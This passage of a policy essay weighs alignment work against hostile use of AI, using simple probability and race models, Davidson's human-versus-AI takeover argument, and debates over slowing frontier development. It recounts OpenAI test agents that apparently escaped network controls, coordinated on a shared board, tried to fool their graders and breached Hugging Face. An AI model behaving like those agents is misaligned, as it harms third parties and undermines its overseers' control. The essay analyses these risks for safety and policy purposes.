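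Perfect alignment helps only in futures that have a misalignment catastrophe and no hostile one. With the original numbers, their total probability is 0.18 if the two risks are independent. It falls to 0.10 if a hostile catastrophe happens only in futures that also have a misalignment one, and rises to 0.20 if the two never happen together. Common causes could therefore remove almost half of alignment's value. If h, the probability of a hostile catastrophe, were 0.50, they could remove all of it, because misalignment catastrophes might happen only in futures that hostile developers would have ruined anyway. So the conclusion that alignment keeps some value unless h is 1 depends on the risks being independent.

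Hostile developers can also build misaligned AI. Because m has to cover everyone's systems, perfect alignment at the careful companies wouldn't reduce it to zero. If m fell only to 0.05, the gain would be 0.135 instead of 0.18. This correction lowers the value of a company's work on its own models but raises the value of safety methods that other developers adopt.

Another correction favours alignment work, because some of it also reduces hostile use. If cutting m to 0.05 also lowered h from 0.10 to 0.08, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes would be about 0.87, compared with about 0.86 if h didn't change. It is hard to say which of these corrections is largest.

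### The breach of Hugging Face

A developer's good intentions don't reliably constrain its own systems. This is the first problem with the objection's fourth premise, which was that a developer's good intentions and alignment work constrain only the systems it builds.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It intended the AI agents in the tests to stay off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without instruction from any human, got round its controls and broke into parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, the platform for open-weight models.

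OpenAI let METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible test problems and were looking for a way to fool the program that marked their answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, though OpenAI also found some that refused.

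The agents obtained only a small amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI already had protections that would probably have helped, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. When it later reran the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A team at the company had also noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before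 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The breach supports only limited conclusions. Three people investigated it for METR over six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The model mainly responsible was an internal one with reduced safeguards, so the breach is poor evidence of how often released models do such things.

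But the agents were misaligned in the sense used here. A company that spends heavily on safety still attacked somebody without wanting to. That is a reason to think m isn't negligible, and to want more alignment work even if every hostile state disappeared. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its largest training runs.

OpenAI also warned that, as such abilities spread, other people may use them deliberately. A hostile state with agents like these would have a powerful weapon, but it would also have OpenAI's problem, and perhaps weaker monitoring. Agents sent into one company's network might go through the network of a hospital, or of one of the state's allies, if that were the quickest way to finish their task.

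### Protection beyond the company

The fourth premise is also wrong in the other direction, because one developer's alignment work can protect people from others. The simplest way is to train models to refuse hostile users, as Claude often did with the missile group in northern Yemen.

Alignment can also make it harder for outsiders to take over an AI agent. During the breach, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A hostile hacker could have posted the same message. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them. If this works, it should reduce both accidents and misuse.

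Defenders benefit from trustworthy AI too, probably more than attackers do. A bank that uses AI agents to repair security flaws has to let them into the systems it needs to keep running. An agent that strays from its task could do as much damage as an intruder. An attacker has less to lose if its agents stray, because the systems belong to someone else. A spy agency that wants to stay hidden in a network for months is an exception, since it needs its AI agents to behave predictably.

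These benefits don't extend to the AI that a hostile state builds or retrains for itself. Alignment work can make that AI less likely to cause accidents only if the state adopts the methods, which raises the question of whether anyone should help it do so.

### Sharing safety methods with a rival

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as an example of a leading country helping itself by giving away a safety method. Both countries were safer if neither set off a weapon by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

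A permissive action link ensures that only a weapon's own government can detonate it, which is much like intent alignment. Soviet leaders could already order an attack, and the device didn't change that, so it mainly prevented explosions they had not ordered. Sharing an alignment method is riskier if the hostile state can't yet trust its AI with a long operation, because the method might give the state an ability it lacks.

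Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The research might make AI more capable in general, as training on human feedback did. It might help the rival catch up. A joint study of how AI could attack a country's computer networks might require that country to reveal how those networks work. The rival might also plant a hidden flaw in software that both sides use.

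Bucknall and colleagues consider four areas of research and judge that two of them, verification and shared protocols, are easier to cooperate on. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Inspectors who only confirm a claim learn less than those who go looking for information. The Open Skies Treaty set a similar limit by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector inside a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a rival that helped to design the checks could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the checks in public and paying people to find flaws.

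Protocols are agreed procedures, for example on when to report an accident or what to do if a model proves too dangerous. They consist mostly of common knowledge, so sharing them reveals little. By the time the paper appeared, several leading Chinese developers had signed voluntary safety commitments in China. Sharing infrastructure is harder because a partner could use computing power meant for safety research to build something harmful. Joint testing can also be difficult because tests for dangerous knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons can involve national secrets.

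The paper compares the risks of cooperation and leaves the specific benefits to later research, so a government can't use it alone to decide whether a particular method is worth sharing. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the careful companies have aligned their own AI perfectly, and the remaining 0.05 chance of a misalignment catastrophe comes entirely from a hostile state's AI. The chance of a hostile catastrophe, h, is still 0.10. Sharing a method that removes the 0.05 is worthwhile only if h stays below 0.145. This limit is much lower than in the earlier example, where alignment could raise h to 0.24.

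It therefore seems sensible to share methods for noticing and stopping AI that has gone wrong, along with accident reports. Any developer can use the news that supposedly isolated agents may find ways to communicate, and it doesn't make the agents much better at attacking. The case for sharing methods that keep an agent working obediently for weeks is weaker. But the two kinds of method are hard to separate, since good monitoring might also persuade a nervous government to use an agent it would otherwise have avoided.

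Deliberate cooperation also makes much more sense with China than with North Korea. China has developers close to the frontier, so a misaligned Chinese model might endanger everyone. There is no sign yet of a North Korean frontier model that could escape human control, and North Korean researchers can read published work anyway. Cooperation with China would also be less new, because China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors.

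### Would a human takeover be worse?

The calculation so far has treated both kinds of catastrophe as equally bad. But if a hostile human with obedient AI would do more harm than a misaligned AI, the tradeoff looks less favourable to alignment. Suppose a hostile catastrophe is twice as bad as a misalignment one, and that we count only the worse if both happen. Cutting m from 0.20 to 0.05 then reduces expected harm only if h stays below about 0.17, rather than 0.24.

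Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that a future in which a person or small group uses AI to seize control of the world might be worse than one in which AI seizes control itself. That person could be the head of an AI company or an elected leader, not only a foreign dictator. Refusal training is a weak defence against people with the authority to remove it.

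Davidson thinks today's AI models are kinder and more honest than most people. He thinks this is because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward AI for appearing helpful and ethical and can watch its behaviour much more closely.

But a human or AI that took over the world wouldn't be average. If AI took over, its developers' methods must have failed at least partly. Davidson suggests that they might have failed to make it accept human control but still given it fairly good values. A human who took over would probably be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in AI, even AI with strange goals. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid disastrous blunders, though a human who followed AI advice might avoid them too.

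Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he gives several reasons for doubt. We know roughly what people value, but the values of future AI could vary enormously, so the AIs that seized power might be much worse than the average. Future training may also consist mostly of automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and AI trained this way might fill the future with projects that have almost no value to people. A dictator who already had everything might also have less reason to hurt anyone. Davidson calls the essay a rough research note and says he isn't very confident in it.

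Readers of the version on the LessWrong forum, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, raised several objections. One thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both whether an AI takes over and what values it has if it does. Another pointed out that neural networks trained with rewards often learn goals quite different from those their trainers wanted. A third came away from the arguments thinking that a human takeover would be better in expectation, but with a lot of uncertainty.

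There was also some disagreement about how nice AI is. One reader cited an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. But in another experiment, groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another. The models had nothing to gain or lose in these games, so being generous required no sacrifice.

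The Hugging Face breach is better evidence, and it mostly supports Davidson's own doubts. OpenAI found that cheating increased during one of the training runs behind the model, and that training then reinforced it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers reward AI only for good behaviour. The agents were so determined to pass a test that many of them ignored their own doubts about attacking a stranger's computers, though they weren't cruel. A much more capable AI with the same priorities might be terrible to live under even if it meant no harm.

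I find Davidson's argument about cruelty fairly convincing, because a sadist with total power is a frightening prospect and a misaligned AI would probably have no interest in torturing people. I am much less convinced by his argument that the AI's values would be decent, because it relies on training methods that have already produced agents like the ones in the breach.

Even if Davidson is right, we shouldn't necessarily leave AI misaligned. One reader suggested comparing a world where alignment barely fails with one where it barely succeeds, since a little more research might change which one we get. A nearly aligned AI would probably keep some human values, so its takeover would be less bad than a typical one. But researchers can also work on making AI kinder in case it escapes control. For instance, Davidson suggests training a coding agent in a simulated company where it has to deal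 with colleagues and customers, instead of rewarding it only for finished code. He thinks this would make a takeover less likely and its results better.

People can also do more to prevent a human takeover than an AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that no institution can restrain a sufficiently powerful AI that aims to disempower humanity once it is loose. But whether someone manages to misuse an obedient AI depends on their access to it, their other resources and who is watching them, and governments and companies can change all of these before anyone tries.

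## The argument that hostile rivals make it right to build first

One way to keep the most powerful AI away from hostile developers is to build it before they do. People who favour this say that somebody will build such AI soon whatever careful people decide, and that the world will be better off if a careful developer builds it first.

This argument conflates the claim that refusing to take part makes no difference, because someone else will do the work, with the claim that taking part makes things better. The first claim, even if true, gives nobody a reason to take part. A chemist may believe that the army will get its nerve gas with or without him, but to show that he should make the gas, he would have to explain what improves when he is the one making it.

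### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down.

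Glover takes the excuse seriously because he thinks we should mostly judge actions by their consequences. He rejects the quick reply "What if everyone did that?", because acting on it can be disastrous when not everyone will do the same. A country in a nuclear standoff might disarm alone because it considered only what would happen if all countries disarmed, and then be annihilated. People who want to build AI first argue similarly against a careful developer stopping while its rivals carry on.

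Glover thinks a better reply is to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something more useful instead. His refusal may slightly change what his colleagues consider respectable, and he can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also encourage more refusals, in what Glover calls a spiral. The scientist could instead take the job and work as slowly as he dares, but then he has to lie every day, and Glover doubts that people can keep such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

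Side effects may also favour taking the job if the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other prospects. Glover thinks we should accept the excuse in such cases, though he adds that we should sometimes avoid publicising our acceptance.

A related excuse is that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers still have no lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm. A company that makes the whole AI industry hurry slightly more is in a similar position.

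Some philosophers think Glover concedes too much. Bernard Williams had already argued that a person's part in a bad outcome matters, as well as how bad the outcome is. In his example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but if a visitor shoots one of them, the soldiers will free the other nineteen. Williams thought it wasn't obvious that the visitor should accept. Glover answers that if the visitor refuses in order to preserve his integrity, other people suffer for it.

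Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a reply that still relies on consequences. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot made a difference by itself. Yet together they killed him, and Parfit thought an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. On this view, the weapons scientist can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have done the work. That makes it harder to justify taking part, but it leaves open what a careful developer should do when the others won't stop.

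The excuse that someone else will build it also fits AI companies less well than it fits Glover's scientist. Only one person can have the job he wants, so if he takes it, his substitute doesn't. AI companies rarely replace one another like this. When former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI carried on, and customers and investors had one more company to choose from. Even if someone else would build the technology anyway, that may be a poor guide to how soon it arrives or how carefully people build it.

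### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the obvious precedent for building first. Scientists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would make an atomic bomb, and the American programme began largely because of that fear. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the work at Los Alamos in 1944 because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using such a weapon. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and Rotblat left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

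This shows that a programme can outlast the rival that justified it, because by then it has staff, money and other uses. It doesn't show that starting was a mistake, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and nobody outside Germany could have known in 1939 that its government would decide against a full-scale effort.

Building the bomb first also didn't keep it from the next rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The American programme thus helped Stalin get a bomb sooner. A defender of the project could reply, perhaps rightly, that he would have wanted one anyway and that a world in which only he had one would have been worse.

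Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, so the weapons scientist's excuse was sound on that point. But Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He might have done that even if he had stayed at Los Alamos, though leaving probably made people more willing to listen to him.

### Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked during the Second World War on predicting the flight of aircraft so that guns could hit them. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company developing guided missiles asked him for one of his reports. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly published his letter in January 1947. He wrote that he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of militarists. He admitted that the researcher could get the old report elsewhere if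 he tried hard enough.

Wiener therefore accepted that refusing would not keep the report from the missile builders, but he refused anyway. American missile development continued without him. The case is weak evidence about whether refusing works, because his report was already in circulation, like an open-weight model that its developer regrets releasing. Any good he did came through the people who read the letter, and nobody has measured that effect.

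### A rival that cheated

The Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence for doubting that a hostile government would stop building dangerous AI because a decent one had. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them, then secretly expanded its own programme.

However, it doesn't follow that the United States should have kept its programme. Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons for decades while America had them too, so the American programme had not led them to stop. America also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union never attacked it with biological weapons. The best-documented victims of the Soviet programme were the more than 60 Soviet citizens killed in 1979 when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

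The United States could tolerate a rival's cheating because it lost little by going without biological weapons. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose far more, including medical research and much of its ordinary military strength. So the Soviet case is a better argument for restraint about particular weapons than for restraint about AI in general.

### A race on paper

In all three histories, it is hard to tell whether rivals made people work more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses this question with a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

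Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

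Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both have chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI would work half the time, and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by 0.01, which is a loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and half of all such races end in disaster.

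In general, the teams settle on a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or on complete safety if that figure is above 1. In the table, *µ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. A higher *µ* makes the race safer because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

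Surprisingly, information makes disaster more likely. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, since a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. The chance is also two thirds if both teams know each other's capability as well as their own. In that case the better team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Real AI companies publish test scores for every new model, so they have a fairly good idea of who is close behind.

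### Should a careful team enter?

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given, but we can use their payoffs to ask whether a careful team should enter a race against a single rival. If the careful team stays out, the rival has nobody to beat and so no reason to skimp on safety.

With *µ* and *e* still at 1, staying out is worth 0 to the careful team, because it regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster. Entering gives it a 50 per cent chance of winning with an AI that works half the time, which is worth 0.25. So the team should enter, even though this raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent.

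Now suppose the team thinks a rival's success would be half as good as its own, so *e* is 0.5, and that cutting corners matters much more, so *µ* is 0.2. Staying out is worth 0.5. If the team enters, both teams drop to a safety level of 0.2 and entering is worth only 0.15, so it should stay out.

The case for building first depends heavily on how bad the rival's success would be. Someone who thinks a North Korean victory would be as bad as human extinction can reasonably accept a large risk to prevent it. That risk is harder to justify if the likely winner is a commercial company in another country. Other people also bear the risk, including many who wouldn't much mind if the rival won.

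The careful team faces these pressures too, despite its good intentions. With *µ* at 1, it would win only one race in eight if it insisted on complete safety against a rival with a safety level of 0.5.

The percentages depend on some strong assumptions. The modeled race ends once, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and those that fall behind keep competing. The teams can't copy or steal from one another. Each team also knows how safe it is, whereas OpenAI didn't when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The model represents hostile use of a working AI only as a lower payoff for the other teams.

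The model also assumes that safety always slows development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The company might have progressed just as fast at a steadier pace. If so, the pressure to cut corners rests partly on a mistake, which companies might be able to correct without anyone else's agreement.

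### A coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made one of the best-known arguments for a democratic lead in AI. He proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly, secure its supply chain and keep adversaries from getting advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer a deal to a contest they couldn't win.

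Amodei explains what he thinks would improve if democracies won, which goes well beyond saying that someone else will build AI anyway. According to Semafor, he also wrote in January 2026 that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

These aims are compatible if the lead is large. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei how his old warnings about races fitted with his support for export controls, he said the two weren't really opposed, and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. The race model partly supports his view. When all developers know one another's capabilities and enmity is 1, the safety level the leader chooses rises from 0.1 to 0.6 as its lead grows from 0.1 to 0.6.

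America's lead over China in computing power looks large. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. But a lead over China doesn't help much if the closest rival is another American company. Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to each other than either is to North Korea, and Anthropic can't use America's lead to take more time for safety while OpenAI is about to overtake it.

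### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to set the pace.

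Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly agree they may have to slow down, but each thinks it would lose too much by doing so alone. If that is true, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still develop AI as fast as it can. It could therefore sign a letter calling for a slowdown with good intentions, though signing requires little of it.

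That September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

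Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others can check their safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
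2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He still wanted democracies to stay ahead by keeping advanced chips from China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, and he said a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His position changed less than the title of the essay suggests. In 2026 he wanted democracies to use part of their lead for safety, whereas in 2024 he had wanted them to use it to win.

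The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei later published a second essay, whose principles for legislation include a speed limit meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the companies regulate themselves. He notes that when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in preserving the current ranking. That is a reason to have governments write the rules, but it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger.

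Karpf also denies that any particular future for AI is inevitable. He argues that technology tends to develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes what makes money. This undermines the premise that somebody will build dangerous AI whatever we do. The companies that assert this premise are also raising much of the money that makes dangerous AI likely.

### Washington's refusal

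President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, and he insisted that the United States keep its lead over China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In the race model, views like these put enmity close to its maximum, where teams take the fewest precautions.

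A government that believes this still has to show that it would lose the lead by slowing down. Parrack doubts that the United States would. He estimates that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let the American company do research 1.9 times as fast. That company could then slow down and still keep up. These rough estimates depend on export controls holding and on American companies being able to keep their models secure against a state, which Parrack says they are not on course to do.

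In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He reasonably asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. AI that greatly speeds up its own development might turn a small lead into a decisive one, but that is a claim about future systems, and nobody has shown how large the effect would be.

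Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, with a treaty that China would also sign. Some opponents of a pause argue as if the only alternative to racing were for one country to stop alone.

China may not be willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. That reaction suggests that using chip controls to gain a lead may also increase enmity. In the race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so a policy that doubles both leaves the leader no safer.

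Another race model, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, has two unequal players. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, that outcome disappears when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when it has fewer chips. If this is right, telling Chinese developers exactly what went wrong at Hugging Face might do more for safety than another round of export controls. But it might not frighten a government that believed its rival was exaggerating the danger.

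### North Korea is not in this race

The race to build frontier AI is mostly among American companies, and between them and Chinese ones. North Korea has no known language model of its own, and Russia builds largely on foreign models. Neither is about to reach the frontier first, so American companies don't have to hurry to beat them.

People can nevertheless shift their concern from one rival to another. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, American concern about the misuse of AI in general turned into concern about China in particular. The Manhattan Project's rival changed in a similar way. There may be good reasons to want to stay ahead of China, but they have to be about China. Kim Jong Un's nuclear tests are not evidence of what a Chinese company or the Chinese government would do with a better model.

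A faster race may even help North Korea and Russia, because they mostly use what other people publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model scores 100 today, that the best score rises by 12 points a year, and that a hostile state is always six months behind. In a year, the best model will score 112 and the state's model 106. If the best score rises twice as fast, they will score 124 and 112. The state will be 12 points behind instead of 6, but its model will be as good as the best model would have been at the slower pace.

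Defenders would have better models too, and could use them to find weaknesses before an attacker does. But they would still have only six months before the hostile state caught up with any given model, and they would have to prepare for twice as much change in that time.

The calculation would change if companies stopped publishing strong models, because a hostile state could no longer follow the frontier at a fixed distance and would have to steal what it wanted. Parrack thinks a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security against China and other states. North Korea's hackers are among the best thieves in the world, so the threat they pose is a better reason to delay the next model until its weights are secure than to build it sooner.

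## Defence, deterrence and treaties against hostile use of AI

Better security at AI companies won't take away the models that hostile states already have. When a group like Kimsuky runs a downloaded model on its own server, others can still try to defend against its attacks, deter its government from ordering them, or get governments to agree on limits.

### When more effort favours the defender

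The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier at a given level of investment. Which side AI favours may depend on how much both sides invest. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws, extra investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

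Suppose an invasion begins with two small armies facing each other across a long border. Doubling both mostly gives the attacker more soldiers to send through the gaps. Once the armies are large enough for the defender to cover the whole border, the attacker has no gaps to use.

The same thing can happen with software, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender both search for them. Each has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so the probability that it can use any given flaw is *p*(1 − *p*).

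| Chance of finding a given flaw (*p*) | Usable flaws, on average | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | over 99% |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% |

AI that raised both attackers' and defenders' chances of finding a given flaw from 0.10 to 0.50 would make attacks easier, while AI that raised them from 0.50 to 0.99 would make attacks much harder. So the same technology could help attackers for a few years and then help defenders. Nobody knows what the chances are for today's software, and programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders may never reach 0.99.

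The calculation also assumes that every fix reaches every computer. Better searching does little for people who don't install the fixes. Suppose a hospital installs only four out of five fixes in time. If both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, the attacker can use about four of them against the hospital, compared with 0.2 if the hospital had installed every fix in time.

Defence seems harder in biology. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all that time, so faster design would barely have helped. An attacker also needs only one pathogen that works, and a vaccine against one pathogen usually doesn't protect people from another.

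Some defences work against many pathogens, such as good masks, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. Protecting a whole population with them costs a lot, but a country with enough of them might contain an outbreak without knowing in advance which pathogen to expect. Heavy investment may therefore favour the defender in biology too, though Garfinkel and Dafoe's two models don't cover disease.

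### Why others catch up with the leader

Defenders usually get some warning, because new capabilities tend to appear first at the companies with the most computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new capability costs $1 billion to train and that the cost halves every year. A state that can spend $100 million has to wait a little over three years. Meanwhile, the leading company spends its next billion on something better, so it stays ahead even as its old capability spreads. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe both effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A hostile state often doesn't have to wait that long, because somebody else trains a similar model and publishes the weights.

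In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Export controls can limit how many countries build the enormous computing clusters needed to train frontier models, but they can't stop someone from running a few chips in a basement, which may eventually be enough to help a novice attack a power grid.

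Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could guard the mines and enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent attempt to keep dangerous AI from spreading would be invasive and ineffective.

Toner's alternative is to treat the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She favours delaying the spread of a dangerous capability if the delay gives defenders time. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping companies that run critical infrastructure change their practices and putting the best models into defensive software early. For biology, her suggestions include screening DNA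 orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is an expert in neither field and offers these ideas as sketches.

### Whether a few months is enough

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier overall and six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Whether that gives defenders enough time depends on what they have to do.

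Some defenders have had a similar amount of time and failed to use it. In March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows, so users didn't have to find the flaw themselves, only install the fix. Two months later, malware called WannaCry used the flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which used the same flaw among other methods and caused billions of dollars in damage.

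AI makes this delay more dangerous because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that an open-weight model can cheaply turn such fixes into attacks. If defenders use AI to find and fix more flaws, they will also publish more of these clues. That is fine for a browser that updates itself within days, but much worse for a hospital scanner or a power station, where somebody has to test the fix and may have to switch off the equipment to install it.

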